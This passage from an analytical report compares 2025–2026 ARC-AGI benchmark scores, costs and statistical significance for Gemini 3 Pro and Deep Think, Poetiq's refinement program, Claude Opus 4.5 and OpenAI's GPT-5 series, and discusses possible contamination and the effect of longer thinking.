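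The same kind of program should therefore score higher with a stronger model, and by December the startup Poetiq had reached 54% with one built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues point out that the method needs a model that knows enough about the subject and a task with a way to check answers. Every ARC puzzle comes with examples that serve as a check, but many practical problems have no equivalent.

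ARC Prize predicted in December 2025 that commercial systems would eventually absorb such improvements. xAI's later models outperformed Berman's program without outside help. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that the model scored 67.1% at its highest effort, for $0.76 a task, and 27.6% at low effort, nearly what Berman got from Grok 4 for $30.40 a task.

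## Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google released the reasoning model Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and announced a slower, more expensive mode for it called Deep Think. On ARC-AGI-2, Pro scored 31.1% and Deep Think 45.1%. In Google DeepMind's comparison table for Pro, the best score by another company's model was 17.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The table below adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's previous model, and a refinement program that the startup Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. The ARC-AGI-1 results come from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The ARC-AGI-2 costs come from ARC Prize (2025) and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

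| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | — | 4.9% | 5.9 | — |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 31.1% | 37.3 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 87.5% | $44.26 (estimate) | 45.1% | 54.1 | $77.16 (estimate) |
| Poetiq's program with Gemini 3 Pro | — | — | 54% | 64.8 | $30.57 |

### The jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro

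Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just under the ARC Prize Foundation's 5% noise threshold on ARC-AGI-2. Five months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 31 more tasks, a difference of more than five standard errors. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro's score was less than double Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Compounding errors could produce this pattern. Suppose solving an ARC-AGI-2 task were like solving four ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row without a mistake. A model that solves 41% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks would then solve 0.41⁴, or about 3%, of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and a model that solves 75% would solve 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Both figures are close to what Google's two models scored. But the same formula gives Deep Think 59%, well above its actual score. It also gives 33% for o3-preview at low compute, which scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, while ARC Prize expected it to reach only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had trained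 o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which may have raised its ARC-AGI-1 score more than its ability on ARC-AGI-2.

Gemini 3 Pro was also cheap, scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.49 a task. o3-preview had reached about the same score for an estimated $200 a task, roughly 400 times as much. The foundation's latest estimate for o3-preview is $26. The *Addendum* describes both of Google's systems as far ahead of Berman's and Pang's Grok 4 programs on ARC-AGI-2. That is true of Deep Think, but Pro beat Berman's program by only two tasks. Pro's real advantage was its price of $0.81 a task, against $30.40 for Berman's program.

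Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) only partly explains the improvement. The model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a larger model does not necessarily need proportionally more computation to run. The card attributes part of the improvement to changes in this architecture. It also mentions reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but does not give the model's size, the amount of computation, or whether the data included ARC tasks.

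The model card lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, two months before the release of ARC-AGI-2. The pretraining text therefore probably didn't include the new public tasks, though the cutoff may not cover data added in later training stages. The ARC-AGI-1 tasks had been online since 2019, and Deep Think used ARC's colour names in its reasoning although the foundation's prompt did not mention them.

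### What Google discloses about Deep Think

Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind introduce Deep Think as an "enhanced reasoning mode" in the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025). According to the model card, it is an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro that improves problem-solving during inference, while the model works on an answer. Doshi (2025) adds in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that it uses "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Gemini 3 Deep Think builds on versions of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at international contests in mathematics and programming.

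On the invented puzzle from the start of this report, a model might use one line of reasoning to test whether coloured cells fall and another to test whether the grid flips. It can also consider both rules in a single chain of thought, but it may stop at the first one that fits.

Google's descriptions suggest that Deep Think is the same trained model as Gemini 3 Pro, run with much more computation per answer. In the app, a user selects Gemini 3 Pro and then switches Deep Think on. However, Google does not explicitly rule out extra training. It also does not disclose how many hypotheses the system explores, whether results from one line of reasoning are used in others, or how the system chooses its final answer.

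Token prices allow a rough estimate of how much output each model generated per task. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) relayed Gemini 3 Pro's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. At that rate, $0.81 buys at most 67,500 output tokens and $77.16 buys about 6.4 million. The model card limits a single output to 64,000 tokens. If that limit applies to each line of reasoning, Deep Think produced the equivalent of about 100 full-length outputs per task, spread over two or more answers.

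### Code execution and the estimated cost

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu state that Deep Think achieved its 45.1% with code execution, as does Doshi. Gemini 3 Pro almost certainly achieved its 31.1% without tools, because Google DeepMind's table lists none for that score, although it specifies them for several other tests, and the foundation's standard conditions exclude them. Google's launch chart seems to mark this difference too. The image description that Kellogg reproduced mentions a legend for tools and a striped bar for Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 score only, but it also inconsistently describes every bar as "tools-off".

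The 14-point gap between Pro and Deep Think may have two causes. Deep Think reasoned for longer, and it could write a rule as a program, run it on the solved examples and check whether the outputs matched. Pang's external software had done the same kind of check for Grok 4.

Google's results without tools show that longer reasoning can help by itself, but not how much it helps on grid puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Deep Think raised Pro's score from 91.9% to 93.8%, removing nearly a quarter of Pro's errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it raised the score from 37.5% to 41.0%, removing only 6% of errors. On ARC-AGI-2, it removed 20% of errors. Longer reasoning alone could plausibly explain that reduction, but testing this would require a Deep Think run without code execution.

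The cost is uncertain because Deep Think had no price per token when ARC Prize tested it. Google first gave it to safety testers and then, on 4 December, to subscribers of its Ultra plan, who don't pay by the token. In its leaderboard notes, ARC Prize describes some costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices and promises a new test once the model is released. That model must be Deep Think, since Pro already had prices. At $77.16 a task, the 120 tasks cost about $9,260. The run would have exceeded the leaderboard's $10,000 limit if the estimate had been just over 8% higher.

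Deep Think's score also has a weaker standing than Pro's. Google labels it "ARC Prize Verified", but according to the leaderboard notes, results marked "preview" are unofficial and may be based on incomplete testing. On 5 December, the day after Deep Think's release, ARC Prize named Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%, as the top verified commercial model, which implies that the foundation did not count Deep Think's 45.1%. The foundation did test Deep Think, so the figure is probably sound, but it should not be treated as a full official result.

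If the cost estimate is roughly right, Deep Think used 95 times as much computation as Pro to gain 14 points, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase. The estimates for o3-preview implied 5 to 7 points, so extra computation at answering time raised the score about as much as it had a year earlier, but the starting point was now 31% instead of 4%. Once again, improving the model was much cheaper than running it for longer. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in 2026 for $0.96 a task, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for an upgraded Deep Think.

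### When longer reasoning is wasted

ARC Prize's clearest example of excess reasoning is ARC-AGI-1 task 4cd1b7b2. Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, or about 70 words, while Deep Think used 138,000, roughly the length of a novel. At Pro's prices, Pro's reasoning would cost a tenth of a cent and Deep Think's would cost $1.66.

Chollet and colleagues compare a chain of thought to a program written in ordinary language, which carries the model from one intermediate state to the next. A longer chain lets the model try and check more rules. In one of their excerpts, Alibaba's open model QwQ 32B considers whether each input row appears three times in the output, then tests the idea on the third output row. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its current solution breaks a requirement and goes back to try other arrangements.

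Further checking helps when the first idea is wrong or incomplete, but if the first idea is right, checking can only confirm it or replace it with a wrong one. Chollet and colleagues observe that the higher reasoning modes use more tokens even on tasks that don't need them.

Deep Think used fewer tokens than usual on this task. Its estimated cost on ARC-AGI-1 corresponds to about 1.8 million output tokens per attempt, assuming two attempts per task, so 138,000 is less than a tenth of its average. Pro's usage fell much further, to 96 tokens, or about 0.5% of its average. A system that starts several lines of reasoning on every task has a high minimum number of tokens, and 138,000 is more than twice the limit for a single output.

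A system that could perfectly identify Pro's correct answers and send only its failures to Deep Think would avoid a larger share of this waste on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2. Pro solves three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so the average cost would fall from $44 to about $12. On ARC-AGI-2, Pro fails 69% of the time, so the cost would fall only from $77 to about $54. The true savings would be smaller because Deep Think already costs less on easy tasks. Most of its ARC-AGI-2 cost therefore came from tasks that Pro could not solve, including the roughly 55% of tasks that Deep Think could not solve either.

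### How Poetiq's program works

Poetiq built its own software around Gemini 3 Pro instead of using Deep Think. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes the method. The model writes a program for each task, the software runs it and checks the result, and the model corrects any errors. The software then combines several independent runs.

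In the published code, which Hale uploaded, several solvers work at the same time, and each receives the solved examples and the test inputs. The software gives every round of every solver a different random seed, a number that controls the random choices in a computation. Solvers with identical instructions can therefore produce different programs. The setting names suggest that the software then chooses among the solvers' answers by vote and uses the number of correction rounds to break ties.

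The vote helps with ambiguous puzzles like the invented one, where both falling and flipping fit the examples. If most solvers write a program for one rule and a few write a program for the other, the vote can select both programs' outputs as the two submitted answers.

Two months earlier, Berman had given up on Python because many ARC-AGI-2 rules seemed too complicated to express in code. Poetiq's result suggests that the obstacle was partly the models' programming ability. The two programs cost almost the same per task, but Berman's scored 29.4% with Grok 4 and Poetiq's scored 54% with Gemini 3 Pro. Much of that difference probably comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which by itself scored nearly twice as high as Grok 4.

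TechTalks reports that Poetiq's system determines on its own when to stop and needs fewer than two requests per problem on average. That average can't describe the verified run, which cost $30.57 per task. Two requests that both reached the 64,000-token output limit would cost about $1.54 at Gemini 3 Pro's prices, so $30.57 implies at least 40 requests per task. The reported average may refer to a cheaper configuration or to the number of answers submitted.

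### Poetiq's official score and its public ones

Poetiq's official result is 54%, which ARC Prize verified on the semi-private tasks and listed in a new leaderboard category for refinements of commercial models. Poetiq's program clearly helped, since it scored 23 points higher than plain Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of more than three and a half standard errors. It solved about 27 more tasks, at an extra cost of roughly $130 per additional task, compared with about $545 for Deep Think by the provisional estimate.

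The comparison with Deep Think is less certain. Poetiq led by 9 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the errors are independent. Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025), the guide to its code, links to a post that advertises a new record "at Half the Cost". That claim uses an estimated price for Deep Think, which Google did not sell by the token. Poetiq's program was probably still cheaper, because Deep Think's price would have to be less than half the estimate for Poetiq's to be the more expensive one.

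Poetiq's other ARC-AGI-2 results are its own measurements.

| Model used with Poetiq's program | Tasks | Score | Cost per task | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 | ARC Prize |
| Systems using models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 | Public evaluation | Over 60% | — | Poetiq |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | — | Close to the Gemini 3 Pro version | About $60 | Poetiq |
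| GPT-5.2 X-High | Public evaluation | 75% | Under $8 | Poetiq |

Poetiq announced the score of over 60% in November, before ARC Prize had tested its program. It acknowledged that many language models do worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, but expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 because ARC-AGI-2's public and semi-private sets are more closely matched. The official score was at least 6 points lower. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between two sets of 120 tasks, and the November systems may also have combined models differently from the version ARC Prize tested.

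Poetiq achieved the 75% result, announced in late December, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. According to The Decoder, Poetiq changed its prompt and code but did not train the model for the task. Poetiq suggested that the program costs less at this setting than at the next one down because the model reaches correct answers sooner. The program would then need fewer rounds of correction.

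Memorisation or tuning to the published tasks may have inflated this score. Poetiq says it never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but it can't say whether the underlying models were trained on them. Its Gemini 3 results can be checked, because anyone willing to pay for the model calls can rerun the published configurations on the public tasks. Land's solver, which had a comparable public score, lost only about 3 points on the semi-private set. A similar drop would leave Poetiq's GPT-5.2 version at about 72%.

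The approach also worked with much smaller models. The Decoder reports that, by Poetiq's own count, a version built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored above 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent a task. When a critic objected that the solver works only on ARC, Poetiq agreed that it is specialised but said the larger system behind it is meant for general use. ARC Prize also described the refinement programs it had seen by December as domain-specific.

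## Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, the model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, about 45 of the 120 tasks, for $2.20 a task. On 5 December ARC Prize still ranked it first among verified commercial models. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 80.0%, five percentage points more than Gemini 3 Pro.

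Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) lists the score in a table whose results are, according to the caption, averages over five trials, with a few listed exceptions. The ARC-AGI-2 score probably comes from a single run instead, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran that test and normally runs each configuration once. The comparisons below therefore assume a single run, which is noisier than an average of five.

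### Why Deep Think's higher score did not count

ARC Prize's ranking left out Gemini 3 Deep Think's 45.1%, which was still an unofficial preview result, and Poetiq's 54%, which came from a program built around another company's model.

Anthropic also left Deep Think out when it claimed the best score on both benchmarks, but for a different reason: it excluded all "deep thinking" models, regardless of their official status. The two systems ran under different conditions. Deep Think could execute code, and its estimated cost of $77.16 per task was 35 times that of Opus 4.5. Deep Think solved nine more tasks than Opus 4.5 at an extra cost of about $1,000 each, while Opus 4.5 solved eight more than Gemini 3 Pro at an extra cost of about $21 each.

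### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5

| Model | Release | Thinking budget | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16,000 | 8.6% | 10.3 | $1.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 32,000 (probably) | 13.6% | 16.3 | about $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 64,000 | 37.6% | 45.1 | $2.20 |

Anthropic's previous best score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model launched in late September, according to BGR's *Claude Opus 4.5 Is Official*. About eight weeks later, Opus 4.5 solved 29 more tasks than Sonnet 4.5, a difference of 4.4 standard errors. Sonnet 4.5's lead over Opus 4 was 1.2 standard errors and could be due to chance. Most of Anthropic's progress on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 therefore came with Opus 4.5.

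The gain was also larger than on any other test in Anthropic's summary table. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, scores rose from 83.4% to 87.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and from 77.2% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Part of the difference may arise because errors compound over a puzzle's steps. If a puzzle takes ten steps, as in the earlier example, reliability per step would have to rise only from 82% to 91% to produce the ARC-AGI-2 gain.

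The comparison also reflects Opus 4.5's larger thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, as well as improvements in the model. The foundation seems to have tested Sonnet 4.5 with at most 32,000 tokens. The *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* notes a marked gain between 16,000 and 32,000, so Sonnet 4.5 might have scored higher with 64,000. Opus 4 had only 16,000. Opus 4.5's budget was four times as large but cost only 14% more per task because Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line with the new release.

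Training on similar puzzles may also have raised Opus 4.5's score. Anthropic trained the model on public tasks from ARC-AGI-1. It first reported using only the training tasks, but corrected this on the day of release to say it had combined the public training and evaluation tasks and split them again. It did not train the model specifically for ARC-AGI-2. However, the model's web data runs to May 2025, two months after the foundation published the ARC-AGI-2 public tasks, so it may include some of them. Anthropic did not train on the semi-private tasks used for the official scores. It is unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If it was not, some of the 24-point gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

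### How much of the score depended on thinking

Opus 4.5 can answer immediately or reason first, in a mode Anthropic calls extended thinking. A token budget limits how long it can reason. A separate effort setting, high by default, influences how many tokens the model uses, and harder problems tend to take more.

Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, a March 2026 copy of the foundation's leaderboard, lists Opus 4.5 with no thinking and with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Anthropic charts ARC-AGI-2 performance across budgets, but its text gives a score only for the largest. The cost of the run is some indirect evidence about the scores at the other budgets.

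Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* lists output tokens at $25 per million, so $2.20 buys at most 88,000 tokens. If the semi-private tasks have about as many test grids as the 172 in the public set, and the model makes two attempts at each, it used at most 31,000 tokens per attempt. After an allowance for the prompt and the written answer, roughly 28,000 tokens remain for thinking, less than half the budget.

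Given that average and the limit of 64,000 thinking tokens per attempt, at least a quarter of attempts must still have used more than 16,000 tokens, and more than a third must have used more than 8,000. Budgets that small would have cut those attempts short. The loss in points depends on how many of them succeeded, and models often think longest about puzzles they fail.

Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% with extended thinking and would probably have lost most of that without it. Models that answer straight away scored 0% in the spring, and Opus 4 reached only 8.6% even with thinking. But Opus 4.5 is a much stronger model, and it may still reason in its visible reply when extended thinking is off. In a mathematics example that Anthropic published, the thinking is a single line that factorises a number, and the rest of the working appears in the answer.

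Extended thinking made no measurable difference on software problems. Opus 4.5 scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a 64,000-token thinking budget and 80.9% without thinking. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scored 51.6% with thinking and 52.0% without. This is probably because a coding agent can run its program, read the error and try again. In the foundation's standard test, a model has no tools and gets no feedback on a wrong grid, so it can only check its work in its own text.

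ARC Prize observes that reasoning models usually gain less and less from more thinking. A later Claude model was already close to the maximum score at high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3% at that setting and 90.4% at maximum effort, a difference of two and a half tasks. Opus 4.5 still had 75 unsolved tasks on which longer thinking might have helped.

### What checking a hypothesis looks like

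Chollet and colleagues quote two fragments of Opus 4.5's reasoning as examples of self-correction. In one, the model tests an arrangement of boxes against a condition it inferred from the puzzle. The arrangement "fails the complete set requirement", so the model returns to "re-examine the box configuration" and look for alternatives. It keeps the condition, so if it had misread the examples, the same check would make it reject a good answer.

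The other fragment shows a narrower check. The model writes that its analysis is incomplete and sets out to "verify the center point at row 9, column 15". Checking one cell is a quick way to reject a rule, because a single wrong colour refutes it. A match is much weaker evidence for the rule, because other cells may still be wrong. Unlike Berman's and Pang's programs, a model working alone has to choose which cells to examine and read them correctly.

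Neither fragment identifies the puzzle or shows whether the final answer was right, so they can't show how often checking corrected a failing attempt. They may also not be the model's exact words, since ARC Prize calls them "reasoning analysis outputs", which could mean summaries.

A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer. In the mathematics example, the correct answer is the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 arrives at 27903/32768 in its working, which would give 60,671, but then answers 237, which is correct. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation, and found that rephrased questions and solutions from the same competition had stayed in the training data. Memorisation is less of a concern for the semi-private puzzles because their answers are unpublished. A model that produces a correct 361-cell grid for one of them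 has almost certainly worked out most of it, even if its written reasoning describes the process badly.

Anthropic lists "less backtracking" among the ways smarter models save tokens. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best result on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Chollet and colleagues treat the ability to go back and try again as a source of higher scores. The two views are compatible if a better model backtracks less on ordinary problems and uses the saved tokens on hard ones. The long average attempt on ARC-AGI-2 is consistent with that explanation.

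### Did Opus 4.5 really trail Deep Think?

Deep Think led Opus 4.5 by 7.5 points, or nine tasks. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the lead is 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about one time in four. The evidence that Opus 4.5 is better than Gemini 3 Pro is slightly weaker, with a lead of 1.1 standard errors.

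On ARC-AGI-1, Deep Think scored 87.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.0%, the same 7.5-point gap as on ARC-AGI-2. Together the two gaps come to about 1.8 standard errors, and equally good systems would differ by at least that much roughly one time in 15. Deep Think was therefore probably more accurate, though its access to code execution may account for some of the lead.

A task-by-task comparison could give much stronger evidence of which system is better, because both faced the same 120 puzzles. Only the puzzles that one system solved and the other failed help distinguish them, and the totals show only that Deep Think solved about nine more of these than Opus 4.5 did. The table shows four ways to reach that difference, ignoring partial credit. The last row is roughly what to expect if the two systems' successes were independent.

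| Solved only by Deep Think | Solved only by Opus 4.5 | Chance of so uneven a split between equally good systems |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 in 256 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 in 20 |
| 20 | 11 | 1 in 7 |
| 34 | 25 | 3 in 10 |

The last row is unlikely, because puzzles that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The lead is therefore probably stronger evidence than a lead of 1.2 standard errors would normally be, but how much stronger depends on the overlap. The foundation could publish these counts without revealing any hidden puzzle.

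The overlap also determines how much a user would gain by combining the two systems. If Deep Think solved every task that Opus 4.5 did, the pair would solve 54 tasks, the same as Deep Think alone. In the last row, the pair would solve 79 tasks, or 66%. A solver that uses several models, like Land's, can gain only from tasks that its best single model misses.

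## The GPT-5 series, from August to December

Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 series cover most of the year's rise, from 9.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, the highest official score of the year. Models labelled "Thinking" reason before they answer, while Pro models are slower, more expensive versions for hard questions.

| Model | When (2025) | Effort on ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task |
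|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August | high | 65.7% | 9.9% | 11.9 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Autumn | one setting only | — | 18.3% | 22.0 | — |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November | high | 72.8% | 17.6% | 21.1 | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December | xhigh | 86.2% | 52.9% | 63.5 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December | high | 90.5% (at xhigh) | 54.2% | 65.0 | $15.72 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The GPT-5.2 costs come from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* also lists $1.90 for the Thinking version. GPT-5.2 introduced the "xhigh" (extra high) setting and the option to adjust a Pro model's effort.

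GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 18 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5, a lead of 2.4 standard errors, and cost slightly less. It also came within about one task of Poetiq's program, at a sixteenth of the cost and without outside software.

### Modest gains until November

GPT-5 brought little progress on ARC-AGI-2. It solved seven fewer tasks than Grok 4 and four more than o3 had at the same effort level in the spring, a lead of about one standard error. Its advantage was price, since on ARC-AGI-1 it came within about two points of Grok 4 for $0.51 a task, roughly half the cost.

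GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1 later scored within one task of each other, though GPT-5.1's price per token was one-twelfth of GPT-5 Pro's. Both nearly doubled GPT-5's score, but each lead is less than two standard errors because the models solved so few tasks. GPT-5.1's run cost 60% more than GPT-5's, so part of its gain may come from longer thinking. The *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* describes a sharp rise between GPT-5.1's medium and high settings.

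### What GPT-5.1 cost

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts GPT-5.1's cost at $17.60 a task and concludes that GPT-5.2 tripled its accuracy for less money. The $17.60 figure is almost certainly a copying error, because 17.6 is also GPT-5.1's score. The *Addendum*, which recorded the leaderboard's results in November, gives the cost as $1.17 a task.

Token prices support the lower figure, $1.17 per task. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, so $17.60 would buy up to 1.76 million tokens per task, or about 600,000 per attempt at nearly three attempts per task, as assumed for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 can produce at most 128,000 tokens at a time, and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have had a limit several times higher. At $1.17 per task, an average attempt would use about 41,000 tokens.

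GPT-5.2 Thinking cost 62% more per task than GPT-5.1 but solved three times as many tasks. The cost of the whole run divided by the number of tasks solved was therefore lower, at $3.59 for GPT-5.2 compared with $6.65 for GPT-5.1.

### How much did the higher effort setting contribute?

GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 42 more tasks than GPT-5.1, a difference of more than six standard errors. But OpenAI ran each model at its highest available effort, which was high for GPT-5.1 and xhigh for GPT-5.2. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest.

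On ARC-AGI-2, however, the two models seem to have used similar amounts of thinking. GPT-5.2's output tokens cost $14 per million, so its $1.90 per task buys at most 136,000 of them. GPT-5.1's $1.17 buys at most 117,000. The newer model used about 16% more tokens per task. A proportional increase in GPT-5.1's score would have taken it from 17.6% to about 20%. Most of the remaining 32 points of GPT-5.2's gain must come from better use of the same amount of thinking.

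Comparing the two models at the same named setting would be less informative, because the names don't correspond to fixed amounts of thinking. A user's test on OpenAI's developer forum, *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, illustrates this. In the test, a model must work out how two people are related from a list of parent-and-child relationships. The token counts below are averages for problems with 64 people.

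| Model and setting | Tokens | Score, 64 people | Score, 128 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 6,731 | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2,070 | 82.5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 4,609 | 100% | 100% |

At high effort, GPT-5.2 used less than a third as many tokens as GPT-5.1 and failed most of the largest problems. At xhigh effort, it solved all of them and still used fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 used on the 64-person problems.

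This result surprised the test's author because GPT-5.2 had scored higher than GPT-5.1 on ARC-AGI at corresponding effort levels. The new setting therefore does not explain all of the improvement on the puzzles. It probably explains some of GPT-5.2's 52.9%, since the model would have stopped thinking sooner at high effort, and a comparison at that level would show a smaller jump.

### Why the jump looks so abrupt

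The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 72.8% with GPT-5.1 to 86.2% with GPT-5.2. The failure rate therefore fell by about half, from 27.2% to 13.8%, which is a large improvement but much less startling than a tripled score.

Compounding errors can connect the two results, as they did for Google's models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored on ARC-AGI-2 about what they would have if each task were like 5.5 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row:

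GPT-5: 0.657^5.5 ≈ 10% (actual score 9.9%)

GPT-5.1: 0.728^5.5 ≈ 17% (actual score 17.6%)

GPT-5.2: 0.862^5.5 ≈ 44% (actual score 52.9%)

The exponent is fitted to the first two models, so only the third line tests the formula. The formula predicts about three-quarters of the jump, and the remaining 9 points are within the combined sampling error of the two benchmarks. It also fits GPT-5.6, from July 2026, reasonably well. ARC Prize lists that model at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where the formula predicts 87%.

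If this explanation is right, GPT-5.2 only needed to make about half as many errors on simpler puzzles, and did not need a new ability. The formula does not explain why the model made fewer errors.

### What OpenAI said had changed

OpenAI attributes the higher scores to "stronger multi-step reasoning, greater quantitative accuracy, and more reliable problem solving", which describes the improvement without explaining it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but this applies to all of those models, including the ones that scored in single digits. The card describes the sources of training data only as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and hired trainers.

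*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* relays the most specific remark, that the company made "improvements across the board, including in pretraining". OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods. It also did not explain how the Pro version works or say whether the training data included ARC puzzles.

Other evidence supports the remark about pretraining. The software developer Simon Willison gives September 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.2's is 31 August 2025. The eleven-month difference suggests that OpenAI trained the underlying model on a substantial amount of new text. OpenAI also raised the price per token by 40% for GPT-5.2, which would make sense if the new model is more expensive to run, though the company justified the increase only by the model's greater capability.

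Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* also points to users' complaints that GPT-5.2 had become worse at some everyday tasks, such as writing practice exam questions. Mowshowitz takes these complaints as evidence that GPT-5.2 is not closely related to GPT-5.1, since a lightly updated model would not normally get worse in this way. The evidence is weak, because a change in later training could have the same effect.

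The improvement probably took longer than the four weeks between the two releases. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, after Google launched Gemini 3, and told employees to concentrate on improving the models. GPT-5.2 followed ten days later, which is far too short a time to pretrain a large model, so most of the work on it must have been under way already. Company executives denied that they had rushed the release.

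### The gain on other tests

GPT-5.2's ARC-AGI-2 gain was much larger than its gains on most other tests. Its score rose from 88.1% to 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and from 76.3% to 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, rose only from 70 to 73. Mowshowitz concluded that the model was not the step change that its headline benchmarks implied.

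Part of this contrast arises because a model that already scores 88% cannot gain 35 points. The gap is narrower when measured by the share of failures removed, which was 43% on ARC-AGI-2, 36% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement is still largest on ARC-AGI-2, possibly because of training on similar puzzles.

In OpenAI's results, the largest gains over GPT-5.1 were on MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. For conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the score rose from 37.8% to 92.0%.

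An ARC grid poses a similar difficulty when a model reads it as text. A 19 by 19 grid becomes 361 digits, many of them identical, and the model has to keep track of each digit's row and column. It also has to recall earlier findings from its own reasoning, and GPT-5.2's average attempt was about 47,000 tokens long. Better recall over that length could prevent many of the small errors that ruin an otherwise correct answer. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has tested whether better recall caused the gain on the puzzles.

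OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 was much better at judging where things are in an image. That improvement is less likely to have mattered, because ARC Prize gives language models the grids as numbers.

### GPT-5.2 Pro's small lead

GPT-5.2 Pro solved one and a half more tasks than GPT-5.2 Thinking, a difference well within sampling error, but cost eight times as much. The extra spending comes to about $1,100 for each additional task solved.

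Pro's higher cost comes entirely from its price per token, which is 12 times that of the Thinking version. At $168 per million output tokens, $15.72 buys at most 94,000 tokens, about 30% fewer than the Thinking version used. Pro may do further work that the token count doesn't include, but OpenAI does not say.

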